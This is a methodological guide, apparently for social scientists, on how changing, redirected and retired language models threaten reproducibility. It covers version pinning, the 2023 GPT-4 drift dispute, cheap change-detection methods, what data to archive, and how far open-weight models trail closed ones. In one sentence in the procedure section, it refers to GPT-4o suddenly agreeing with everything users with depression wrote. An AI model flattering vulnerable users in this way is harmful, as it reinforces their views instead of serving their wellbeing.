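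#### What a version name guarantees

The first defence against a model changing during a study is to request a fixed version, but a model's name doesn't always show whether it is fixed. According to Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot even though it has no date, while the older "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot. Researchers therefore have to look up what each name means.

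A fixed model name also does not guarantee consistent behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that snapshots with the same date "are identical across all platforms and do not change", and OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. The weights may well stay the same, but a routing bug can still affect responses. In its account of the 2025 bugs, Anthropic made no exception for customers who had requested a dated snapshot.

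OpenAI used to return a code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, identifying the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt, account and settings throughout. The dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers. They concluded that the code cannot identify a stable system. OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated, and its newer API does not return it. Ristea and Mavroudis did not test whether the answers changed along with the codes, so most of the variation may reflect routine differences between servers.

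### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions under dated names, so the update was public. The study measured the change in behavior for people who used the general name, which OpenAI moved from one version to the next.

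In the first draft, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money, and they took the result as proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. They then tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Across both tests, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always guessed that it was composite. Neither version did the divisions needed to check.

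Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from a long, expensive first stage of training, which the company does not repeat. Later, cheaper training shapes how the model responds to a given prompt, and companies redo it regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that Chen and colleagues had shown a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of ability. They made the same point about the coding test, in which the June version put formatting marks around its code and Chen and colleagues counted the result as not directly executable.

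Chen and colleagues partly answered these objections in their revised paper of October 2023. They added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version got about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, so it was not just guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor probably found otherwise because they used different composites. They excluded numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random and so included many divisible by 2 or 5. The March version could apparently spot these easy cases, and the June version called almost everything composite. With the formatting marks stripped out, accuracy on the coding test rose from 52% to 70%.

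The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer to the prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have restored the earlier performance, but a researcher who kept using the same prompt from March would still have got different results in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and call such changes a serious obstacle to reproducible research.

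Another of the paper's tests is a better example for researchers to follow. The team gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 about 1,500 questions from opinion surveys, and 27% of the answers differed between versions. When they ran each version twice on the same questions, the answers differed on 2.8% of them for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Because this ordinary variation was much smaller than 27%, they could conclude that the update had changed the model's answers.

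### Log probability tracking

Chen and colleagues' method requires thousands of questions, so it is too expensive for constant use. DailyBench, a 2025 project, ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that a one-letter prompt was enough to detect a change in the model.

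Their monitor sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, of which most providers return up to 20. The reply itself doesn't matter. Almost any change to a model's weights slightly alters all its probabilities, so the list of numbers works as a sensitive gauge. The numbers also fluctuate for the reasons He's team described, so the monitor compares averages over several requests. For each token i, it takes the average log probability before (aᵢ) and after (bᵢ) and calculates

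S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

In an invented example, a researcher sends ten requests in May and ten in June, and the API returns three tokens each time:

| Token | Average in May | Average in June | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "y" | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −1.60 | −1.30 | 0.30 |
| "?" | −3.00 | −3.40 | 0.40 |

S is 0.90 / 3 = 0.30. If a token is missing from one reply, the monitor assigns it the lowest log probability in that reply.

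Whether 0.30 is large depends on how much the numbers vary even when the model stays the same. A permutation test can check this without assuming anything about their distribution. The researcher shuffles all 20 replies, splits them into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If the model has not changed, the split between May and June should look like any other split. If S reaches 0.30 in only four of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.004, and she can conclude that something probably changed.

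Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. They made these versions by retraining a model for a few steps, deleting weights or adding random noise. They compared the method with a test of 100 algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer pieces of text. The accuracy figure is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

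| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year, checking hourly at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The gap in accuracy between log probability tracking and the algebra questions may be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour for a year, so a researcher who sends 50 requests before her study and 50 after it would spend less than a cent.

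The method needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them, and GPT-6 Astra does not return them. The method checks only the first token, so it would miss a change that just made long answers end sooner. A positive result does not show what changed or whether the change matters for the study, because the method can detect a single step of retraining, which might not alter any of a sociologist's labels.

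### Hosts change open-weight models too

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. They counted only large, sudden shifts, so they probably missed some smaller ones.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of observation |
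|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 1 | 0.3 | 13 | 3.0 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but also because those models changed more often. The providers in the first five rows averaged 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, while Azure, xAI and OpenAI together averaged 0.27. If changes are spread evenly over time, the chance of a change during a three-month study is about one in four on a typical endpoint from the first group and about one in sixteen on one from the second.

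These results count against the claim by Michaelov and colleagues that hosted open-weight models solve the versioning problem. OpenAI, which publishes no weights for the models in question, was the most stable of the large providers. One of its endpoints, a GPT-4o snapshot, showed no change between June and December 2025, then returned 129 different system fingerprints in two months of 2026. The periods differ, but most of the changes behind those fingerprints probably had little effect on the answers.

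None of the changes in the count was confirmed. Of the four companies the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius acknowledged that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may also be trivial. At one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored one version of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 at several hosts in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, but at DeepInfra nearly every check gave a different result. A month later their monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

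In the most drastic case, the host Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 in January 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. Together listed this in its changelog, but a script that still requested the old model would have kept running without an error. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable as long as hosts disclose them.

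Researchers can check a host by running a sample of their prompts on a downloaded copy of the model and comparing the results with the host's. If the results differ, they can change hosts or finish the study on the downloaded copy. A team that uses a hosted open-weight model should name both the model and the host in its paper, and check the endpoint as carefully as it would check a closed model's.

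### Endpoints that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for the many APIs that don't return log probabilities. It uses short prompts called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature 0, most prompts always get the same first token, but a border input sometimes gets one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other because of the small rounding differences described above. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

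Border inputs are surprisingly easy to find. The monitor sends many random short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that got more than one answer. It then sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears. To check the endpoint later, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the shares. If a prompt had answered "A" 26 times out of 50 and "B" 24 times, and all three new replies are "A", the share of "A" has risen from 52% to 100%, a distance of 0.48. One prompt is weak evidence, because a prompt evenly split between two answers gives three identical replies a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The method therefore averages over several prompts, and in the field the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

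In tests on altered open-weight models, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also uses only text reached 0.88 at a cost of $67. The researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. On a separate group of 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes in 23 days, including Together's redirection of the Mistral model.

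These results do not cover any of the leading closed models, which many researchers most want to use, because the team left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. B3IT also requires access to the first token the model produces, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. It would probably fail on GPT-6 Astra too, because that model always reasons before it answers and does not show its reasoning in full.

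Leshin and colleagues' monitor is a more expensive alternative that compares ordinary answers. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, turns the answers into lists of numbers and tests whether their distribution has shifted. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The prompts stay the same for every model, whereas a researcher may have to search for border inputs again after each change.

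No test of this kind can show why the answers changed. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a provider's hidden instructions can alter a model's text so much that a test wrongly indicates that the provider swapped the model. A researcher who finds a shift should report it and its date without accusing the provider. Researchers would need the provider's help to be certain. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which secure hardware signs each answer to prove which weights and settings produced it, but providers do not yet have the infrastructure to offer this at scale.

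### A procedure for a single study

Most research teams need to know whether their results would have come out differently at the end of the study than at the start, which doesn't require hourly monitoring. The best test is a fixed set of prompts taken from the study itself. Suppose the sociologist from the earlier example is using a model to label her 12,000 answers as they come in over ten weeks. She has already labelled 500 by hand and sets aside 200 of these as her check set.

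The researcher keeps everything she can constant. She requests the most specific model version the provider offers and checks the documentation to confirm that the name is not a pointer that could later lead to a different version. She explicitly sets the reasoning effort and, where the model accepts one, the temperature, because the company can change the defaults. She also subscribes to the provider's release notes.

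Before the study starts, the researcher measures ordinary variation by labelling the check set five times, at different hours and on different days. She uses the same account, region and type of request as in the main study, since faults can affect one route and not another. Two runs might typically disagree on 3% of the labels, or six out of 200.

**She should choose a threshold before seeing any results.** If the model hasn't changed, a new run will disagree with the first one on about six labels, and on 14 or more only about once in 300 checks. If an update raises the disagreement to 10%, a threshold of 14 will catch it more than nine times out of ten. She should also compare each run with her own hand labels, category by category, because a new version could be just as accurate overall and still label more answers as "pay" and fewer as "working conditions".

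She runs the check set every week and once more after the last answer, mixing its items in with the ordinary requests so they reach the same servers. Eleven checks take 2,200 requests. At a cent per request, as in the labelling example, that is about $22 on a top model, or five times as much with heavy reasoning. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, she can add the one-letter test at almost no extra cost.

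If a researcher has a model label all the men's answers in March and all the women's in April, an update on 1 April will look like a difference between men and women. Randomising the order of all the answers before labelling prevents this, even if she never notices the update.

Before the study starts, the researcher writes down, ideally in a preregistration, what she will do if a check shows that the model has shifted. This stops her from choosing whichever set of labels gives the more interesting result. She repeats a failed check the next day, because the cause may be a temporary fault. If the shift has gone, she relabels the answers from the affected days. If it persists, she relabels everything with the version now available and validates the new labels by hand, and her budget should cover both.

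Studies with live participants can't be rerun, so psychologists measuring how a chatbot shifts people's views on nuclear power should randomly assign participants to conditions within each day. That way, an update affects all conditions alike. If a check detects a change, they can analyse the conversations before and after that date separately and report both estimates. Their ethics board should also ask who would notice a change and who has the authority to pause the study. If a chatbot that talks to people with depression suddenly starts agreeing with everything they write, as GPT-4o did, the team has to stop the study before dealing with reproducibility.

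If the checks find no difference, a large and lasting change is unlikely, but they can't rule out a rare fault. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 200 items would have included one or two bad answers, well within ordinary variation. Papers should report how many items the team checked, on which dates, and how much two runs disagreed before the study began, so that reviewers can judge how large a change the checks could have missed.

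## Keeping results checkable after the model is retired

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its code-writing model, that it would switch the model off that Thursday. It suggested replacing Codex with GPT-3.5, which was worse at some tasks, according to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of AI Snake Oil. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex "for a limited period of time", but did not say how long or who would qualify. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an older list of its retirements, gives two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so the extra time may have lasted about nine months.

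### What the companies promise now

Notice periods are longer than they were in 2023. OpenAI promises at least six months for its general models and three months for specialised variants, such as coding versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can also give less notice for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027, half the notice it promises for general models. One user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this was "without required notice".

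OpenAI and Anthropic email retirement warnings only to customers who are using the model at the time. A team that collected its data in spring and is waiting for reviews in autumn may not receive one.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and switched it off on 30 November 2026, after 14 months, less time than most doctoral projects take. Requests for the model now return an error on Anthropic's own service. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates, so a researcher may still find a retired Claude model there for a while.

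Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are studying. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic does not promise to let anyone use them, because its costs grow with the number of models it serves. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose that model in the chat app, and researchers can request it on the API. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but probably few academic groups could afford it.

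Google may answer a request for a retired model with a different one. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. An old script may therefore still return answers, which is worse than an error message for anyone checking a published result. A student who hasn't read the announcements and reruns a 2025 study could report a failed replication without having queried the original model. Google says requests for retired models typically fail on Google Cloud, its separate service for businesses.

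New users can lose access to a model before its shutdown date, and people who want to check somebody else's study are often new users. In June 2024 OpenAI restricted one version of GPT-4 to existing users, a year before its planned shutdown. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, describes a similar restriction.

### Retired models in medical research

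Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in medicine in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for abstracts published since January 2022 that mentioned AI or language models, excluding reviews and commentary. They used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the names of any models applied to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of the results and judged 96.2% of the extractions accurate. The researchers then dropped vague names such as "ChatGPT", kept the 50 most common models and looked up their retirement dates.

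The final sample had 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers, with each paper counted once for every model it used. Commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were consumer products with no version history. In 41.6% of all mentions, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. In 256 mentions, the model had been retired before publication. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

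Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract describes a search up to March 2026 that found 61,077 abstracts, while the main text gives July 2026 and 65,955. The yearly counts stop at the first quarter of 2026 and add up to exactly 8,931, so March is probably right for the main results. The text lists 182 papers for GPT-5, while the table lists 170. The gap between publication and retirement is given as a median of 538 days in one place and a mean of 546 in another, which could both be correct.

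The missing retirement date for GPT-4o, which 1,302 papers used, matters more. The table lists none, although according to the text the three most-cited models all have announced dates. OpenAI has since set one for GPT-4o. If every paper using GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini fell within the two-year window, the share would rise from 41.6% to about 58%. Most of those papers probably came out after January 2025, so the true share is likely over half.

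The big retirements that Wolfrath and colleagues listed for October 2026 took place. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had shut down versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. The tracking site endoflife.date gives the same end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Together, the four models retired that day account for 3,920 mentions, or 44% of the total. GPT-5, due to close on 11 December, was still available in early December. The table lists a retirement date of 20 October for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about six weeks before Google began redirecting requests.

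Wolfrath and colleagues read only abstracts, so they had to give every paper that named "GPT-4" the same retirement date, even though some authors may have used a snapshot that OpenAI retired earlier. Their figure estimates how many results nobody will be able to rerun, and it is little evidence of how many of those results are wrong.

### An attempt to rerun published studies

A study can also become impossible to rerun while its model is still available. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences that had run experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those included code and data that looked complete, but the team could get only five to work. They ran each one up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500,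 and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that held 95% of their own results.

| What the study tested | Published figures inside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | None | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in code | About two thirds | Partly reproduced |
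| Extracting structure from log files | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

The translation study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but the reruns gave 46% to 55%. The study did not say which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team rerunning it had to choose one, and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from that choice. The code-summarising study had relied mostly on Codex, so most of it could no longer be checked.

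Withdrawn models caused only some of the failures. Of the 85 papers, 50 had no public code or data, or files too incomplete to use. Of the 18 that looked more promising, six had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, and five depended on a withdrawn model. The team did not ask the original authors for help, which might have made some of the studies reproducible. The results therefore show what someone can do with the public files alone, which is probably all a reader will have ten years from now. The reruns cost between $30 and $450 a study, so money was not the obstacle.

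For four of the five studies, Angermeir and colleagues used snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI shut down in October 2026. They published software that automates the reruns, but it now needs different models.

### Rerunning a study and replicating its finding

Computer scientists usually call a result reproducible when another team gets it using the original study's materials, and replicable when another team gets it using its own. Other fields use the words differently. In practice, reproducing a study that used a language model means rerunning it with the same model, prompts and data, while replicating it means testing the same finding with another model. Once a company has withdrawn a closed model, outsiders can only replicate the studies that used it.

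A successful test on another model still fully supports the finding, and may even be better evidence than a successful rerun, because it shows that the finding doesn't depend on one company's product. But a failed test is much weaker evidence against the finding than a failed rerun would be, because the failure may only reflect a difference between the two models.

The code-summarising study, for example, found that adding certain information to the prompt improved the summaries. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test with the GPT-3.5 version they could still get, the extra information helped slightly for Java and made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. The newer version may have needed different prompts, or the original benefit may have been fragile, and no experiment can settle this without the old version.

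Researchers also can no longer run new tests on a retired model. In the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor could test the March and June 2023 versions on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered both. Nobody can repeat that test now, because OpenAI set 26 March 2026 as the last day for the March version and switched off the June version in October.

How much a model's retirement matters depends on the claim. The mathematician with a proof loses nothing, because readers can check it without the model. The sociologist loses little, because anybody can label her survey answers again, by hand or with a newer model. The legal scholars who reported that a closed model spotted 86% of unfair clauses lose much more. Nobody can repeat their test, and readers can check the scoring only if the scholars saved the model's answers. The psychologists who studied a chatbot's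 effect on people's views can show later readers what it wrote, but nobody can find out how it would have answered other participants.

### What to save

Researchers should save enough for someone without access to the model to recompute every number in the paper.

| Save | So that a later reader can |
|---|---|
| The model's full name, the company or host, and whether the team used an API or an app | Identify the system |
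| The date and time of each request, and the model name returned with the answer if there is one | Spot a redirection or date a change |
| Every prompt exactly as sent, including spacing and formatting | Send the same text to another model |
| All settings, including defaults, and the version of the API | Match the conditions as closely as possible |
| Every response unedited, with refusals, errors, retries and any log probabilities | Score the answers again |
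| The code that turns responses into results, with the version of every library | Recompute the figures |
| The hand labels and the instructions for labellers | Validate a different model on the same items |

A tidied-up prompt in an appendix is not enough, because formatting alone can change a model's accuracy. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, whose guidelines appear below, cite research in which it did so by up to 76 percentage points. The API version also matters, because companies remove settings. Anthropic's version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, so a script that set it to 0 will fail.

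The raw responses are the most important item and the easiest to lose, because many scripts save only the label. If each of the political scientist's 50,000 newspaper articles takes about 5 kilobytes together with the model's answer, one pass takes about 250 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. For an agent, the record has to include every step and everything the tools returned, because the web pages it read may change or disappear.

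The files belong in a repository with long-term storage, such as Zenodo or Figshare. One paper that Angermeir and colleagues examined had a badge for making its materials available, but the repository had since expired. Some material can't be public. For copyrighted articles, the team can publish identifiers and labels so a reader with a library subscription can rebuild the input. Interview transcripts can go into a restricted archive if the consent form allows it and the ethics board has agreed.

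A simple test of the archive is to ask a colleague outside the project to reproduce the paper's main table from it, on a clean computer with no API key. If the colleague can't, later readers won't be able to either.

#### Timing

Researchers can plan around retirement dates. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, and OpenAI includes a shutdown date, once set, in the model information that a script can request. A team choosing a model in December 2026 could lose Claude Opus 4.6 as early as February 2027 but would have Claude Fable 5.2 until at least November 2027.

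Even the longer period can be too short for peer review. A team that collects data in spring and submits in June might get reviews in October that ask for another experiment. It is safer to run the experiments reviewers are likely to request, such as different prompt wordings or a second validation sample, while the model is available. When a company announces a retirement, the team should use the remaining weeks to finish them.

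### Adding an open-weight run

When a study runs an open-weight model alongside a closed one, later readers can rerun the open-weight model after the closed one is retired. Wolfrath and colleagues prefer open-weight models to closed ones for work that has to stay reproducible for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines, and want authors to archive the weights with the manuscript.

Suppose the sociologist's closed model matches her hand labels on 92% of answers and an open-weight model matches them on 85% (invented figures). Three years later, a reader downloads her files, runs the open-weight model and gets 85% again, which confirms that the prompts, data and code are complete. The reader can then switch to a newer model and see whether low pay is still the most common reason for leaving. Running both models also helps the sociologist before publication. If low pay accounts for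 31% of answers with one model and 24% with the other, she learns that the share depends on the model, and she can use her hand labels to see which figure is closer.

A second run on another model matters most when the claim is about models in general or about a method, as in the code-summarising study. A technique that works on only one closed model may become unusable when that model is retired. For labelling studies, a second run is an inexpensive safeguard, and a random sample of a few thousand items is often enough. Mathematical proofs don't need a second run. Studies of a particular product don't either, because results from another model are little evidence of how that product affected its users.

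Running the same study on an open-weight model doesn't make the closed model's result checkable. If the two models disagree, the closed result still has no independent support. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the 85 papers they examined made no comparison with an open model, but they did not test whether the papers that did were easier to replicate. The research team also has to download the weights, or at least record a version that others can download, since a hosting service may change the model it serves. The open-weight model has to be strong enough to do the task, because readers learn nothing from a comparison with one that can't.

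### Reporting guidelines

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice. Its eight guidelines cover topics including model versions and settings, prompts, logs, baselines, human validation and limitations. One is to use an open model as a baseline. Each guideline separates what researchers must do from what they should do, and a table shows which guidelines apply to which kind of study, from labelling text to building benchmarks. The guidelines are for software engineers, but little of the advice on versions, prompts and logs is specific to that field.

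TRIPOD-LLM, the best-known medical equivalent, is a reporting guideline for studies that use language models in healthcare, so it mainly concerns what authors disclose. Wolfrath and colleagues cite it for the need to report the exact model name, version, access date and prompts. Baltes and colleagues also advise on study design, including the open baseline. The checklist by Michaelov and colleagues covers the earlier decision of whether a closed model can support the claim at all.

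Guidelines disagree about how much to disclose. Navarro and colleagues, writing for researchers in human-computer interaction, suggest reporting a prompt in proportion to its importance for the paper's claims, to spare authors time, cost and pages. Baltes and colleagues, who contrast their position with this one, ask for fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. Retirement strengthens the case for fuller disclosure, because nobody can work out a missing prompt by trial and error once the model is gone. Authors can also put prompts in an online supplement, which has no page limit.

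The available evidence suggests that papers often omit details needed to check their results. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues checked, eight identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", 29 gave the temperature and 50 gave the prompts. In medicine, Wolfrath and colleagues describe adherence to reporting checklists as inconsistent. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, which covers 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, found modest improvements in recent years but lasting gaps in code, documentation and version details.

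Most of these papers predate the guidelines, so they show why the guidelines were needed but not whether the guidelines work. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the papers to which reviewers had awarded a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements about a year later. Their sample of working studies was too small to tell whether a badge or an exact version number makes a result easier to reproduce.

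Wolfrath and colleagues suggest that publishers add a field for the model version and the date of the queries to each paper's record. An editor could check the field in seconds, and anyone could search for the papers that a model's upcoming retirement will affect.

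## Choosing an open-weight model

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that people upload between one and two thousand models a day to Hugging Face, the main public repository. Many are altered copies of better-known models, and a researcher can ignore nearly all of them. She first has to find out whether any open-weight model is good enough for her study.

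### The gap to closed models

Researchers usually express the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in time. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several earlier flagship models were also two to six months behind.

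Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many tests to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models. The gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, which Epoch AI described as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

Other estimates are longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put that model about eight months behind the leading American ones. To combine nine tests into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes

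P(model i solves question j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI scaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving a question, DeepSeek's predicted chance is about 25% and GPT-5.5's is about 81%.

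The individual results help explain why estimates differ.

| Test | Could developers have seen the questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | Only through limited exposure | 46% | 63% | 79% |
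| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on published tests but much worse on unpublished ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, the model looked only about two months behind. It may have been trained on material similar to the public questions, or DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited it, and CAISI's figures do not show which. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A researcher whose documents have never been online should therefore expect a gap closer to the private figure.

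The gap also depends on the skill. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some long simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and just under seven months earlier on the long ones. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

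Some of the variation comes from how the gap is measured. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days to 93 between 4 November and 3 December because a month had passed without a better open-weight release. AISI did not use the developers' own endpoints or tune its set-up for each model, and thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented processors and first reproduced one of the company's published scores, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap.

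All these figures describe the largest open-weight models, which few departments can run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best model for each size of machine, using an index on which the leading open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points in September. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points behind. For a researcher with one GPU, the lag is much longer than four months. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the leading models of up to a year earlier.

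### Comparisons on research tasks

A general gap in performance between open-weight and closed models matters little if both can easily do the task. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compares five open-weight models run on local hardware with four commercial models used through their APIs, on 34 classification tasks from political science. It scores them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserved it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that got it).

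F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, the best API model scored only 0.015 points higher than the best local model. Local models matched or beat the API models on nine of the 34 tasks. The API models had the clearest advantage on tasks that had many labels or required several judgments about each text.

Hilbig picked the best local model and the best API model for each task after seeing the scores. His figures therefore show the best performance available on each task. A researcher who has to choose a model beforehand will sometimes pick a worse one, whether she uses local models or APIs.

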